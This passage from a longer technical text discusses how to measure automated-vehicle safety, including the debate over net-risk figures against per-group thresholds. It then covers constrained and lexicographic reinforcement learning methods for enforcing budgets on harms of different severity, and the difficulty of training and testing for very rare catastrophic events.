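These methods need the probabilities of very rare injuries, which take an enormous number of ordinary simulations to estimate. *Efficient Injury Risk Assessment for Automated Driving Systems Using Subset Simulation* (Gyllenhammar, Åsljung and colleagues, 2025) tested a cruise control with emergency braking and a limited view while other cars cut in ahead of it. Subset simulation gave injury probabilities comparable to those from ordinary random simulation, but used less than a thousandth as many samples. Extending precautionary safety from a few accidents to everything that can happen to a car is still an open research problem, according to the 2025 safety argument by Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren.

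### The case against one net-risk figure

Public debate about automated cars often focuses on whether they kill fewer people than human drivers. In 2017, a German ethics commission proposed that regulators license automated driving only if it promises to cause less harm than human driving. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) accept this condition as necessary but deny that it is sufficient.

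They object partly because nobody can measure the figure when it is most needed. Human drivers in the United States cause about one death per 74 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that a fleet does better would take about 222 million miles without a death, and Koopman and Widen put robotaxi companies' experience in 2023 at one to three million miles each. A faulty software update could also cause a cluster of crashes across the fleet that earlier mileage would not have predicted.

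The comparison with human drivers can mislead too. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest, so a fleet that stays on safer roads looks safer than it is. Koopman and Widen also imagine automated cars with 10% fewer deaths than the average car, entirely because they all have automatic emergency braking. Turning on the computer driver makes each of these cars more dangerous, but the 10% figure doesn't show this.

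Their other objections would apply even if the figure were measured perfectly. Suppose deaths fall by half, but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. Koopman and Widen doubt that the public would accept this, or any large shift of risk onto people who are already vulnerable. They also argue that the law judges a driver's conduct in the particular case, so saving a thousand lives would not excuse one homicide. Similarly, US regulators tend to order recalls for specific dangerous features rather than ban a car for its overall crash rate.

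Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, goes further and rejects weighted figures altogether. Under such a figure, a developer that prevents one passenger's death could use the risk saved to let its cars run some red lights. Koopman thinks better weights would not solve this problem, because any single figure lets the safety of one group outweigh that of another. He would instead require a car to meet a separate threshold for each concern. The thresholds include net harm no worse than human driving, no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group, and obedience to road rules unless there is a good reason to break them.

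Koopman's thresholds have the same structure as the Quantitative Risk Norm, but most of them are not grades of injury. The fleet that kills only children at school buses could meet every ceiling in the norm. Developers also look at more than the total. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) describes the safety framework of the robotaxi company Waymo. The framework's acceptance criteria have five dimensions, including the potential severity of a crash, the car's role in the conflict and the level at which to aggregate results.

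### The case for it

The main argument for using the net figure is that people die while a safer technology waits for approval. Koopman and Widen credit a 2017 report by Kalra and Groves with popularising the view that cars 10% safer than human drivers are good enough to deploy. The United States has about 40,000 road deaths a year, so a 10% reduction across all traffic would save about 4,000 lives a year.

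Koopman's own thought experiment shows how a strict threshold could lead to more deaths overall. Automated cars replace all human drivers and annual deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but every victim is a child in a school-zone crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. Koopman expects the headlines to be about the children, and thinks this would be justified. Yet rejecting the fleet would mean 30,000 more deaths a year. Even if a child's death counted three times as much as an adult's, the 10,000 deaths would count as 30,000, still fewer than the 40,000 under human drivers.

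Much of Koopman's argument concerns what the public will accept. An article from the University of York likewise warns that a net safety benefit may not satisfy society or the courts when an automated car directly causes avoidable deaths. Companies therefore have good reason to worry about such deaths, but public anger isn't evidence that the fleet with more deaths is better.

Severity ceilings can also favour the more dangerous of two cars, as the invented example shows. Both of these designs have the same contribution matrix as before:

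| Design | Slow collisions | Fast collisions | Light injuries | Moderate injuries | Deaths | Verdict under the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,400 | 5 | 980.5 | 423.5 | 1 | fails |
| B | 1,200 | 45 | 844.5 | 391.5 | 9 | passes |

Design A fails because it exceeds the ceiling of 400 moderate injuries. Compared with B, it causes 136 more light injuries and 32 more moderate ones per billion hours, but 8 fewer deaths. Most people would prefer A, and almost any plausible weights would give it the better net figure. A regulator could raise the ceiling for moderate injuries, but would need to compare injuries with deaths to justify the change.

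Supporters of separate thresholds can reply that developers rarely have to choose between two fixed designs. The fleet in Koopman's thought experiment speeds through red lights near schools, and its developer could probably fix that. A threshold gives the developer a reason to do so, whereas a net figure that is already far better than human driving gives it little. But if the fix delays the whole fleet, each month of waiting means 2,500 more deaths. Keeping the cars out of school zones until they are fixed would prevent most of those deaths and also protect the children.

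## Training with several budgets, or with a strict ranking of harms

With a budget for each severity class, a training algorithm can do much of the adjusting that the ACAS X engineers did by hand.

### One multiplier for each class

The algorithm works with a single expression, the Lagrangian, which combines the reward with the amount by which each class exceeds its budget:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda_k\big(J_k(\pi)-d_k\big),\qquad \lambda_k\ge 0 .$$

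It changes the policy to raise $L$ and the multipliers to lower it. Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, describe the goal as a saddle point, where neither kind of change makes further progress. One round of training goes like this:

1. The agent runs a batch of episodes with its current policy, and the algorithm records the reward and each of the $K$ costs separately.
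2. The algorithm averages each cost over the batch to estimate $J_k(\pi)$.
3. It makes an action more likely if the reward that followed, minus each cost times its multiplier, was better than usual for that situation.
4. It updates each multiplier by the same rule as for a single budget, $\lambda_k\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda_k+\alpha\,(J_k(\pi)-d_k)\big)$.

Without the floor at zero, a robot far below its budget for scuffed walls would eventually earn a bonus for every scuff.

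Budgets of different sizes need rescaling. Suppose a flight-control policy causes minor events at twice their ceiling of 10⁻³ per hour and catastrophes at a thousand times their ceiling of 10⁻⁹ per hour. The excess is 10⁻³ for minor events and about 10⁻⁶ for catastrophes, so with equal step sizes the multiplier for minor events rises about a thousand times as fast. If the designer first divides each cost by its ceiling, the excesses become 1 and 999, and the multiplier for catastrophes rises faster.

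The policy can break its budgets while training continues. *SafeDiSTL* (2026), a paper on teams of agents, notes that a finite number of updates based on sampled episodes does not enforce the constraints at each iteration. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that an agent can avoid all violations during learning if the designer already has a strictly safe policy. The method uses pessimistic estimates for costs it has not yet measured well. Without a known safe policy, the total violation stays below a constant.

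### Weights found during training

The multipliers act as weights, but they depend on the environment. Suppose the delivery robot chooses to take $x$ units of extra care near walls and $y$ near people. Each round, it delivers $10-x-y$ parcels, scuffs $a/(1+x)$ walls and injures $b/(1+y)$ people. Its budgets are 1 scuff and 0.001 injuries per round.

In the first building, $a=2$ and $b=0.004$. The robot needs $x=1$ and $y=3$ to meet both budgets, so it delivers 6 parcels. For $x=1$ to be the best choice, a little more care near walls must reduce the penalty by exactly as much as it reduces deliveries, which gives $\lambda_1=(1+x)^2/a=2$. The same calculation for injuries gives $\lambda_2=16/0.004=4{,}000$.

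| Building | Scuffs without care | Injuries without care | Multiplier for scuffs | Multiplier for injuries | Parcels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.004 | 2 | 4,000 | 6 |
| More people | 2 | 0.006 | 2 | 6,000 | 4 |
| Wider corridors | 0.8 | 0.004 | 0 | 4,000 | 7 |

In the wider corridors, the robot meets its scuff budget without trying to avoid scuffs. Each update lowers the scuff multiplier until it reaches zero, and scuffs then no longer affect the policy. At a saddle point, $\lambda_k(J_k-d_k)=0$ for every class, so a class that stays below its budget carries no penalty.

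The first building's weights of 2 and 4,000 would not suit either of the other buildings if a designer kept them fixed. In the building with more people, the robot would cause 0.00122 injuries per round, 22% over budget. In the one with wider corridors, it would give up about a quarter of a parcel per round to prevent scuffs that were already within budget.

The multiplier of 4,000 parcels per unit of injury budget is the rate at which keeping to the injury ceiling reduces the number of parcels in one building, and nobody had to judge how bad an injury is compared with a scuff to find it. Loosening the injury budget from 0.001 to 0.0011 would bring in about 0.36 more parcels per round, close to the 0.4 calculated from the multiplier.

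*Constraints as Rewards* (2025) takes automatic weighting further by defining a robot's whole task as constraints, with no separate reward to maximise. The algorithm therefore sets every weight between the objectives.

### How much randomness K budgets require

The robot with a vase budget did best by choosing at random between two routes. The 1989 article on multiple constraints showed that, with long-run average costs, $K$ constraints never require randomising in more than $K$ states. Eitan Altman's textbook *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) gives a slightly stricter limit. If a finite problem with $K$ budgets has a solution, some optimal policy uses at most $K$ randomisations. A random choice between two actions in a state counts as one randomisation, and a choice between three counts as two.

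This follows from the linear program behind the problem, whose unknowns are how often the agent takes each action in each state. With $S$ states, the program has $S$ equations, which keep the visits consistent with how the environment moves the agent, and $K$ budget inequalities. Such a program has an optimal solution with at most $S+K$ unknowns above zero. Every state that the agent visits needs at least one action, which leaves at most $K$ extra actions, with no more than one for each budget that the policy uses up.

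A policy under the four aviation ceilings therefore needs at most four randomisations, even with millions of states. With a budget for every failure condition, the limit could be in the hundreds.

A regulator may want no randomisation at all, but this makes the designer's problem much harder. McMahan (2025) explains in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that if the agent may randomise, linear programming finds the best policy under average budgets in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If the agent may not randomise and there are two or more budgets, finding any policy that meets them, regardless of its reward, is NP-hard, so no known method solves every such problem in polynomial time.

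### Budgets that overlap or conflict

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning*, examined why training becomes harder as constraints are added. Their example is a car that must stay in its lane, avoid collisions and keep above a minimum speed. Each constraint has a gradient, the direction in which changing the policy's parameters changes the constraint's cost fastest. If two gradients point almost the same way, the constraints are redundant, and penalising both makes the agent overcautious. Vase contact and vase velocity in Safety Gymnasium overlap similarly. If two gradients point in nearly opposite directions, the constraints conflict, and the agent can get stuck near its initial behaviour.

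Xu, Liang and Lan published an earlier algorithm, Constraint-Rectified Policy Optimization (CRPO), in 2021. It handles one constraint at a time. Ganai, Gong and colleagues explain in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that CRPO takes a step to increase the reward if the constraints hold, and otherwise a step to reduce the violation. It has no multipliers to tune. With several constraints, it picks one at random, which Yao and colleagues consider inefficient when there are many.

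Gradient shaping, their own remedy, puts the constraints in random order at each update and keeps the first. It keeps each later constraint only if its gradient is neither nearly the same as nor nearly opposite to the gradient of any constraint already kept. It then picks one of the kept constraints at random and scales its gradient by the share of constraints kept.

In one test, a simulated drone earns reward for flying in a circle. It has budgets for crossing a boundary and for flying too fast. A harder version adds a budget for flying too slowly. The results below are averages over four standard algorithms, each trained five times. The utilisation shown is the highest among the budgets.

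| Constraints used in each update | Reward, two budgets | Utilisation, two budgets | Reward, three budgets | Utilisation, three budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 230 | 0.84 | 312 | 1.75 |
| One at random | 425 | 2.21 | 633 | 3.06 |
| The most violated one | 242 | 0.84 | 314 | 1.70 |
| Gradient shaping | 367 | 0.92 | 551 | 1.01 |

The usual method, which applies all the penalties at once, met both budgets in the easier version but exceeded its worst budget by 75% in the harder one. Gradient shaping exceeded it by 1% and earned 77% more reward. But when a simulated car drove to goals under two budgets, picking one constraint at random gave slightly higher reward and slightly lower utilisation than gradient shaping.

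Yao and colleagues changed CRPO to use multipliers, so the row for one constraint at random doesn't test the original algorithm. Ganai and colleagues ran the original on standard benchmarks, where it generally kept to its cost limit but rarely earned more reward than an ordinary multiplier method.

Gradient shaping shuffles the constraints without regard to severity, which is a drawback when the constraints are severity classes. If preventing injuries conflicts with preventing scuffs, each update drops one of the two constraints, and half the time it drops the one on injuries. The multipliers partly compensate, because a class that keeps exceeding its budget gets a larger penalty in the updates that include it. The convergence proof also has an error term that grows with the number of dropped constraints, so it guarantees only that training settles near a solution.

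Work from 2026 has concentrated on slow multipliers, conflicting updates and changing budgets. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, note that an agent behaves unsafely while its multiplier is too small and overcautiously once it has grown too large. They add a temporary correction whenever a cost exceeds its budget, and the correction is larger when the cost is less sensitive to the policy's parameters. If a cost is 0.4 over budget and moving the parameters by one unit lowers it by 2, the parameters have to move 0.2 units. If one unit lowers it by only 0.5, they have to move 0.8 units. With several budgets, each gets its own correction.

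*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) proves that its updates improve both reward and safety whenever the two conflict, provided that the gradients are exact. In practice, an algorithm has to estimate the gradients from samples.

Multiplier methods usually have to retrain the agent when a regulator changes a budget. Some methods that learn from recorded data avoid this by taking the remaining budget as an input. Ni and colleagues found that a standard method of this kind severely exceeded its limits when several budgets changed at once to combinations not in the data. Their alternative, CORMA, uses a small network for each constraint to predict how much reward the agent can still earn within that budget. Another network weights these predictions according to the current situation. CORMA handled new combinations better and took 37% less time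 per decision than Transformer-based methods.

### Dangerous situations that an average hides

An ordinary multiplier sets the same penalty in every situation, whether the agent is in a crowded lobby or an empty corridor. Zhou, Booher and colleagues (2024) argue in *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications* that an agent may then behave dangerously in rare situations, because these barely affect the average cost. They want the expected future cost to stay within its limit from every situation the agent can reach, which requires separate multipliers for each situation.

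Their method, Objective Suppression, approximates those multipliers from predicted future costs. It multiplies the reward's influence on training by $e^{-\kappa Q}$, where $Q$ is the predicted future cost of all kinds and $\kappa$ is a setting. With $\kappa=3$, the reward keeps 97% of its influence at a predicted cost of 0.01, but only 5% at a predicted cost of 1. The influence of each kind of cost grows in proportion to that cost's predicted value.

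Zhou and colleagues combined this with Recovery RL, an older method in which a second policy takes over when a critic predicts danger. They tested the combination in a driving simulator, with three training runs per method.

| Method | Reward | Collisions | Lane departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalties | 159 | 0.55 | 63 |
| Recovery RL | 125 | 0.24 | 33 |
| Recovery RL with Objective Suppression | 83 | 0.078 | 13 |

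Compared with Recovery RL alone, collisions fell by two-thirds and lane departures by 61%. Reward fell by a third, a loss Zhou and colleagues call small. On proprietary data from thousands of miles of real driving, a variant of the method reduced the collision rate by only 2% but harsh braking by 38%.

Fixed weights caused trouble in their other test, in which a simulated four-legged robot had to reach a target without hitting obstacles or collapsing. When Recovery RL put a high weight on collapsing, the robot ignored the obstacles, and when the weight was low, it tended to collapse in front of them. Objective Suppression reduced collisions from 6.5 to 4.4, with 5% less reward and about as many collapses. Another setting reduced collisions to 2.9, but collapses rose from 0.42 to 0.54. The method still uses a fixed weight for each kind of harm, and its formal version sets the same limit for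 every kind, so a designer would have to extend it to reproduce a table of ceilings.

In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to supply the multiplier for each situation. The usual update rule makes this training oscillate severely, because an overshoot in one situation spreads to similar ones. Their stabilised version did better than earlier methods on safety and reward.

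### Hard and soft constraints

An agent can be allowed to use up a budget for minor harms, but Ganai and colleagues argue that a budget is unsuitable for a hard constraint such as avoiding collisions. Their 2023 method, RESPO, learns to estimate the probability that the agent will ever violate a constraint, starting from its current state. The estimate is 1 if the agent is already violating one, and otherwise the average estimate for the next state. Where the safest policy could avoid any violation, the agent maximises its reward subject to committing none. Where even the safest policy would fail, the agent minimises the total violation and returns to safety if it can. In intermediate cases, the estimated probability determines the weight of each aim.

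One test of RESPO combined several constraints by having two drones fly through a narrow tunnel. The hard constraints were to avoid the walls and to stay more than 0.5 metres apart, with the walls taking priority. The soft constraint was to stay within 0.8 metres of each other to communicate. With RESPO, the drones never hit the walls and usually kept far enough apart, but they broke the soft constraint while one waited for the other to pass. Under three other methods, drones hit the wall. The test covers one small task and sets no maximum probability of violating either hard constraint.

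Newer reachability methods can also treat each harm separately. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) describes an extension in which every constraint has its own prediction of future harm and its own multiplier. The method in *Beyond Hard Constraints* tracks the remaining budget for each cost and allows only actions that are safe for all of them. A robot that had used up its vase budget could not take a route that risked breaking another vase, however much of its scuff budget was left.

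### Different kinds of limit for different classes

A designer can also set a different kind of limit for each class. If $C$ is the total cost of one kind in an episode, the main options are:

| Kind of limit | Requirement | Example for the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Average | $\mathbb{E}[C]\le B$ | At most 2 scuffed walls per round on average |
| Probability | $P(C>B)\le\delta$ | At most a 1% chance of breaking more than one vase in a round |
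| Ban | $P(C\le B)=1$ | Never drive faster than walking pace within a metre of a person |

A ban on injuries themselves would probably be impossible to meet, since someone could trip over a stationary robot. Ganai and colleagues note more generally that in a random environment even the safest policy often has some chance of a violation. Designers can more realistically ban actions that the robot controls. Aviation has a comparable rule, which forbids designs in which any single failure would be catastrophic, whatever its probability.

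*Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) uses different penalties to represent limits on averages, probabilities and worst cases in one framework, which extends to combinations of them. The agent keeps track of its accumulated cost, and the algorithm penalises only episodes that exceed the limit. In the paper's example, the limit is 4, two routes earn 8 at a cost of 5, and another earns 3 at a cost of 3. An ordinary multiplier has to exceed 2.5 before the route within the limit becomes the best, because it penalises that route too, while a penalty on over-limit routes alone only has to exceed 1.

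McMahan's 2025 algorithm is the first to approximately solve problems that have different kinds of constraints in polynomial time. It gives the agent an artificial budget, which the agent divides among the situations that might come next. Suppose a robot may break 0.1 vases on average from now on, and its next action leads to a cluttered hall with probability 0.2 and an empty one with probability 0.8. The robot can allow itself 0.5 vases in the cluttered hall and none in the empty one, because 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. For a ban, the algorithm replaces the average with a maximum, so every situation that could come next must meet the limit on its own. For a probability limit, it counts a cost of 1 if the episode's total cost is too high.

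The algorithm rounds these budgets to keep the calculation manageable. The resulting policy earns at least as much as the best policy that meets the limits exactly, but it may exceed each limit by a tolerance $\epsilon$. For a probability limit, the tolerance adds to the permitted probability, so a ceiling of 10⁻⁹ means little unless $\epsilon$ is that small or smaller. With $m$ constraints, the guaranteed running time grows in proportion to $1/\epsilon^{3m}$. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁹, that factor is 10²⁷ for one constraint and 10¹⁰⁸ for four. The result assumes a fixed number of constraints. If the number of constraints grows with the size of the problem, even finding a policy that approximately meets the limits becomes NP-hard.

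### Ranking harms

Some researchers rank harms instead of setting a ceiling for each. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train an agent to do as well as possible on the most important objective, then as well as possible on each later objective without doing worse on any more important one. The method is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words in a similar way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

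One algorithm for ranked objectives predicts how well each action will do on each objective. It keeps the actions whose predictions for the top objective are within a small tolerance of the best, then compares those on the next objective. Another trains the policy on each objective in turn, using multipliers to keep it from getting worse on the more important ones. Neither guarantees safety during learning. With a ranking, the designer doesn't need to know in advance how safe the agent can be. This is an advantage over budgets, which may be impossible to meet.

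But a ranking doesn't determine how rare any harm must be. Suppose the designers of two airplanes each choose between two policies, and the ranking puts catastrophes first, minor events second and reward last.

| Airplane and policy | Catastrophes per hour | Minor events per hour | Meets both ceilings | Best under the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First airplane, A | 5×10⁻¹⁰ | 5×10⁻⁴ | yes | no |
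| First airplane, B | 4×10⁻¹⁰ | 5×10⁻² | no | yes |
| Second airplane, C | 10⁻⁶ | 5×10⁻⁴ | no | yes |
| Second airplane, D | 2×10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | no | no |

For a fleet that flies 75 million hours, choosing B over A prevents 0.0075 catastrophes and causes 3.7 million more minor events. On the second airplane, C is the better policy under the ranking, but it would cause 75 catastrophes over the life of the fleet. The ceilings would require the designer to reject both policies and change the airplane.

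A tolerance can correct the first choice. If differences in the catastrophic rate below 2×10⁻¹⁰ are ignored, A and B tie on catastrophes, and A is chosen because it does better on minor events. The second choice stays the same, because the tolerance is measured from the best available rate, however bad that is. Small tolerances also require very accurate predictions. Skalse and colleagues show that with a discount factor $\gamma$, a tolerance of $\tau$ at each step can lead to a total shortfall of up to $\tau/(1-\gamma)$ on the top objective, or $100\tau$ if $\gamma=0.99$.

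*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) derives such rankings from axioms about rational preference. Under a ranking, the smallest gain in the top objective outweighs any gain in a lower one, and no single expected total can represent that preference. Evans and Verlander's objection applies to ceilings but not to rankings, because if a designer tosses a coin to choose between two policies, the mixture ranks between them. Two unacceptable policies therefore can't combine into one that ranks above both.

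Developers of automated cars have used rankings too. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for specifying the behaviour of cars at the company nuTonomy. A rulebook is a set of rules in order of priority, and each rule measures how badly an outcome violates it. If avoiding a pedestrian ranks above staying in the lane, the car should swerve across the line when it can't do both. The order doesn't specify how often the car may get into such a situation.

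A designer can combine a ranking of harms with a threshold for each. In *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent learns from recorded data, first minimising the most serious cost, then the next, and finally maximising reward. Each cost also has a threshold. If a policy can meet all the thresholds, the ranking doesn't affect which policies are acceptable, and the problem is again a CMDP with several budgets. When the thresholds can't all be met, the ranking determines which threshold the agent should give up first.

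### Harms too rare to learn from

Even with separate budgets, a class of harm with a ceiling of 10⁻⁹ per hour supplies almost no events to train on. Suppose an agent trains for a million simulated flight hours, in batches of 10,000, and causes catastrophes at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the ceiling. It has a 90% chance of never causing one in training. If it never does, the estimated rate is zero in every batch, and a multiplier that starts at zero stays there.

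If a catastrophe happens, the estimated rate for that batch is 10⁻⁴, or 100,000 times the ceiling, and the multiplier jumps. A policy exactly at the ceiling would produce the same jump once in 100,000 batches on average. A few events aren't enough for the algorithm to distinguish the two policies.

The theoretical guarantees reflect this difficulty. Zuo and He's algorithm, which also has to learn the thresholds, may accumulate violations that grow like $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ episodes. The average violation per episode then shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, so reaching 10⁻⁹ would take 10¹⁸ episodes, ignoring constants. The guarantee by Yang and colleagues uses a number of samples that grows like $1/\epsilon^2$, which is also 10¹⁸ for an error of 10⁻⁹. These are upper bounds, and a particular task may need far fewer episodes or samples.

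Testing the finished policy has a firmer minimum. It takes three billion event-free hours to show with 95% confidence that the event rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour. A simulator running a million one-second steps per second, about as fast as CRAX on its quickest tasks, would need 125 days to cover those hours. If the designer then retrained the policy, the test would have to start again.

Designers can train on warning signs that occur more often than the catastrophes themselves. Suppose one in 10,000 dangerously close approaches between aircraft ends in a catastrophe. A ceiling of 10⁻⁹ catastrophes per hour then becomes a ceiling of 10⁻⁵ close approaches per hour, which a tester can check in 300,000 hours. But the designer also has to show that the ratio is no worse than one in 10,000, which takes 30,000 close approaches without a catastrophe. At 10⁻⁵ per hour, that many close approaches would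 take three billion hours, as long as testing the catastrophe ceiling directly.

Starting each simulation in the middle of a close approach avoids waiting for one to occur. Subset simulation, which Gyllenhammar and colleagues used for automated cars, similarly concentrates computation on the runs that come closest to an accident. The close approaches used as starting points have to match those the trained policy gets into, so the designer must collect them again whenever training changes how the aircraft flies.
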